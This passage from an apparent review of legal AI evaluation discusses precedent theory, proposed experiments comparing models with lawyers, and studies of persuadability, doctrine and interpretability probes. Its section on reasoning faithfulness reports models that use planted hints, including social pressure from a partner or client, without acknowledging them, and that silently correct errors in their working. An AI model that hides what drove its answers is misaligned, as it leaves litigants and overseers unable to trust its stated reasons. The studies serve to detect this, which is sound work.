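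Grant Lamond and others defend a separate role for precedent and analogy. On Lamond's account, a later court can respect how the first court ranked the reasons without first agreeing on a general rule. A judge may recognise that a case about an exploding coffee urn should be treated like one about a collapsing scaffold before she can state the principle that connects them. Alexander and Sherwin would reply that she must be relying on some principle, even if she can't yet put it into words.

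Formal tests can't settle this dispute, because the reason model can be described either way. Take the precedent in which the plaintiff won because of her security measures (F6), despite her disclosure in negotiations (F1). Horty would say it ranks F6 above F1, while Alexander and Sherwin could say it sets a rule that a plaintiff wins if she took security measures and has no weakness other than disclosure in negotiations. Both descriptions give the same answer in every new case.

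The dispute affects what a good score means. If Alexander and Sherwin are right, a model that applies the rule correctly has done the specifically legal part of the work, and the rest is moral judgment, which the tests don't cover. If Lamond is right, deciding consistently with how an earlier court weighed the reasons is a separate skill, and tests of consistency come close to measuring it. On either view, someone has to decide which facts count as reasons, and the tests supply that decision to the model in advance.

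### Comparing models with lawyers

Two experiments would do most to settle whether formal tests measure legal skill.

In the first, practising lawyers would take the same tests as the models. Half would get the full instructions, including the definitions and the hierarchy. The others would get only the two cases and the question of which differences matter. If lawyers with the instructions scored nearly 100%, a low score would count against a model. If they also scored around 30%, the hardest task would be a poor test of both lawyers and models. The answers from lawyers without instructions would be compared with the answer key. If these lawyers agreed with one another but not with the key, the key would be wrong about the law. If they disagreed with one another, the question would have no single legal answer.

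The second experiment would check whether formal scores predict the quality of finished work. Comparing average scores across models would be simplest but imprecise. With 28 models, the number in the study that compared exams with Chinese cases, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.74. A better design would compare individual items. Each model would take the formal test on a pair of cases and write a memo about the same pair, and lawyers who hadn't seen the formal results would mark how well the memo handled the differences between the cases. A few hundred pairs would show whether a model that misjudges a distinction in the test also misjudges it in the memo.

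This experiment needs a control, because more capable models will tend to do better on both tasks. The tester could add a third version of each item with the same structure but meaningless words in place of the factors. If the meaningless version predicted the lawyers' marks as well as the legal one, the formal test would be measuring general puzzle-solving ability. If the legal version predicted them better, that would be evidence against the critics' view that the test measures only puzzle solving.

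## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons it uses

Lawyers who grade a model's memo can see the reasons it gives, but not whether those reasons produced its conclusion. People disagree about whether that matters in law.

### Justification and discovery

Philosophers separate the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. On one view, only justification matters in law. The parties, the appeal court and the public read a judge's opinion and check whether it holds up. If it does, it doesn't matter if she first reached the result on a hunch. An unfaithful explanation from a model could then still meet every legal requirement. Volokh's contest fits this view because its judges score only the finished text.

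Prakken describes this argument and replies that the law often allows more than one outcome, in which case a judge can write a sound opinion for any of them. Suppose a judge may properly grant or refuse bail to each of a hundred defendants, and refuses it mostly to foreigners. Each opinion could survive an appeal, but the pattern would still be unjust. Prakken adds that bias can also affect which arguments and evidence go into a decision, and that the worry is arguably greater for briefs and complaints.

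Human judges can also leave influences out of the reasons they give. In the war-crimes experiment that *Judge AI* repeated with GPT-4o, the general's character affected the federal judges' decisions, but their written reasons never mentioned sympathy. Posner and Saran point out that a model trained on published opinions would therefore be unlikely to learn about such influences.

A tester can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a judge. This makes hidden influences much easier to find in models than in judges.

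### What models leave out

The best-known early evidence is a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's explanations did not reflect its learned preference for option A. The study also included examples of racial and gender bias. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer reasoning models write much longer working before they answer.

Researchers usually test these models by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a note that the answer is C. When the hint changes a model's answer, they check whether the model acknowledges it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also reports a keyword count in which open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers.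 A litigant who saw only the final opinion would therefore miss most of the hints acknowledged in the reasoning.

The percentages depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) rated reasoning models 69.7% faithful with a Claude Sonnet model as the grader and 82.6% faithful with a method that relied partly on matching text patterns. Models of every family were less likely to admit using a hint that applied social pressure than one that involved breaking a rule. In a law firm, such pressure would most obviously come from a partner or client who has made clear which answer they want.

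Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A legal tester could ask whether the plaintiff should win and, in a separate conversation, whether the defendant should.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic because it tests whether explanations help to predict what a model will do, and on average they do. Only about 7% of frontier models' explanations misled every model trying to make the prediction, compared with about 15% for two small models. Explanations helped least on a set of moral dilemmas and most on medical data about diabetes. Hard legal cases are probably more like the moral dilemmas.

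These findings are compatible, because an explanation can omit a planted hint and still be a fair guide to what the model does when there is no hint. A model's written steps also tend to be faithful when it needs them to get the answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Qwen3 judged far more distinctions correctly when it wrote out its steps, so there is more reason to trust its steps on that task than on a question it could answer without them.

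Even then, some of the steps may not affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their working and correct it without saying so. In a legal opinion, this would leave a false statement supporting a correct result. A tester can look for this by inserting an error into the working and seeing whether the answer changes, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does outside law. The error could be a claim that the precedent involved no nondisclosure agreement.

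### Naming an authority and relying on it

In law, a tester can also change the authority a model cites for its answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu and colleagues replaced precedent names with "Doe v. Roe", and they also changed the legal question while keeping the facts of a case fixed. For example, a model might have to decide whether prison staff violated a detainee's right to private life by reading the detainee's medical letters, and then whether reading them was inhuman treatment.

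Seven open-weight models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed when the authority changed in only 30% to 77% of the court cases and 43% to 50% of the questions about clauses in nondisclosure agreements. The prompt told the models to name an authority, so the high naming rate is weak evidence that they relied on it. The same verdict can also be right under both authorities, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a model ignored the change.

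The team therefore looked separately at the contract questions where the right answer differed between versions. There were only 12 per model, and the models changed their answers on 50% to 67% of them. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. This seems right, but these results don't show that the models ignored the clauses. If a model answers each version correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, its answer will change with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². The models were right on 58% to 77% of the contract questions, so by this formula 51% to 64% of their answers would change. Models that relied on the clauses but often misread them would have produced much the same result.

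### How far decisions move with the advocate

Suttle and Lillis tested what sways models in cases where either outcome is defensible. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some using the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side, always written by different models.

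Each advocate argued both sides of each case, so if the advocates' skill had no effect on a judge's rulings, each would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two advocates' wins in *n* contests. A score of 0.25 means that one advocate won 75% of the time. Across the judges, the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average.

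The table shows five of the judges. The second column gives the strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest. The third shows how often the result changed when the two sides' arguments swapped places. For the last two columns, the judge first decided without any arguments and then read one argument for the opposite result, either on its own or after a reminder of its earlier answer.

| Judge | Strongest beats weakest | Result changed with order | Changed after one argument | Changed after one argument and reminder |
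|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 are for their higher reasoning settings, and those for DeepSeek and GPT-5-nano are for versions with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns.

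Following the better argument isn't a fault in a judge. GPT-5-nano looks the most independent in the second column only because it barely distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. The order of the arguments should never matter, but some of the changes in the third column may be ordinary variation between runs. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, and its 11% is within that range. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases. Its 18% looks like a real effect of order, unless reading arguments made its answers less stable.

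It isn't clear what made the stronger advocates stronger. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case, it beat a version of itself without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal substance mattered to some extent. But the judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard.

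Sometimes a model named a winner that seemed to contradict its reasoning. A reader would notice the contradiction, but not the effect of order. Real judges had supported both outcomes in all these cases, so a model could write a respectable opinion for whichever side the order favoured. Prakken's reply describes this situation. No human judges took the test, so it is unknown whether they would do better.

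### Whether doctrine guides the outcome

Legal realists say that judges decide cases on grounds other than doctrine and use doctrine to justify the result. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether doctrine does more than justify the result when language models decide cases. They gave seven model set-ups the facts of 13 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly, and asked each to predict whether the Court had found a violation and to write the reasoning.

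The researchers varied how much doctrine the models received. Some prompts gave only the facts, or the facts and an outline of the Court's four-step test. Others added passages from the Court's own guide, material from a map of the connections between the Court's legal concepts and precedents, or both. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 merged the guide passages and map material into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider, without indicating how to decide.

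The table gives the share of correct outcomes across all seven set-ups, GPT-4o's results, and the average score for the written reasoning. Most of that score comes from model graders, which compared the reasoning with the Court's.

| Doctrine supplied | Correct outcomes | GPT-4o, correct cases of 13 | Reasoning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 10 | 0.64 |
| Four-step test | 75% | 10 | 0.64 |
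| Passages from the guide | 80% | 13 | 0.68 |
| Map of concepts | 87% | 12 | 0.71 |
| Passages and map | 90% | 13 | 0.71 |
| Merged outline | 96% | 13 | 0.78 |

Telling a model only the structure of the test made almost no difference, but giving it the content of the doctrine changed its decisions. A reader could not have learned this from any single opinion.

The improvement may be partly due to leaked answers. The Court decided the 13 cases after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so GPT-4o could not have memorized the outcomes. But the guide dates from 2025 and may discuss some of the cases, and GPT-5, which wrote the merged outlines, has training data up to September 2024. Still, the passages can't have revealed every answer, because GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got only 7 cases right with them, compared with 11 without them.

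Better reasoning was only weakly associated with correct outcomes. Engel and colleagues used a score for reasoning quality to predict whether a model had reached the right outcome, and got 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The link was even weaker when the models had passages from the guide. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved doctrine makes up for poor reasoning. The model graders may also have been inaccurate, and with only 13 cases, a few unusual ones could hide a stronger link. Raina and colleagues found almost no link in their study of the same court.

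### Looking for factors inside a model

All these experiments change the prompt and observe the output. In their October 2026 study, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley instead looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used short generated passages that each expressed a particular factor.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers, without changing the model, to find a weighted sum that separates, for example, passages that describe security measures (F6) from passages that don't. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something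 recognisable, so they can check whether one responds to security measures.

Zhang and Ashley scored both methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Linear probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. Single autoencoder features scored from 0.86 to 1.00, while sets of five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

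These results do not yet show legal understanding, because the features may respond only to vocabulary. A simple word-counting program could also tell these passages apart almost perfectly. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best signal both for whether others could reverse-engineer the information (F16) and for whether the defendant had done so (F25). The two factors involve the same vocabulary, but a precedent may contain one without the other.

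A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Two of Bench-Capon's 1993 networks received every claimant's age as input but didn't use it. A probe could have found the age there, but that would have shown nothing about how the networks reached their outputs.

### Changing the signal

To show that a model uses a factor, a researcher has to change the signal for that factor inside the model and see whether its decision changes. Zhang and Ashley leave this test to future work. Outside law, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes autoencoder features linked to a model's written reasoning and measures how far the probability of its answer falls. In the Gemma models it tested, the effect weakened in the early to middle layers and then recovered, so a legal version of the test should try several layers.

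In the earlier precedent, a plaintiff won because of her security measures (F6). A nondisclosure agreement (F4) also favoured her, while her disclosure in negotiations (F1) counted against her. The prompt gives that precedent, the court's reason, and a new case with the same three factors. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the language model's internal signals for the new case. The reason model of precedent determines what the decision should be after each change.

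| Change inside the model | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F4, F6 | F1 | Plaintiff must win |
| Suppress F6 | F4 | F1 | Open |
| Suppress F4 | F6 | F1 | Plaintiff must win |
| Add F21, defendant knew it was confidential | F4, F6, F21 | F1 | Plaintiff must win |
| Add F16, others could reverse-engineer it | F4, F6 | F1, F16 | Open |

The second and third rows are the most informative. A model that follows the precedent would change its answer only for the loss of F6, because the court relied on F6, whereas a model that only adds up the plaintiff's strengths would treat the loss of F4 and the loss of F6 alike.

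The researcher would need controls. Suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength should change nothing, and deleting the security measures from the text should have the same effect as suppressing F6. If deleting them changes the answer and suppressing F6 does not, the feature is probably one the model doesn't rely on, or one of several that carry the same information. The model must also get the unaltered case right. The three models in Zhang and Ashley's study are unlikely to, because they are small base models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

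The same experiment would test the model's written reasons. Suppose that suppressing F6 changes its answer from "plaintiff must win" to "open". If the explanation now says that the new plaintiff lacks the security measures on which the first court relied, it has changed along with the decision. If it still lists security measures among her facts and gives some other ground for calling the case open, it omits what changed the answer.
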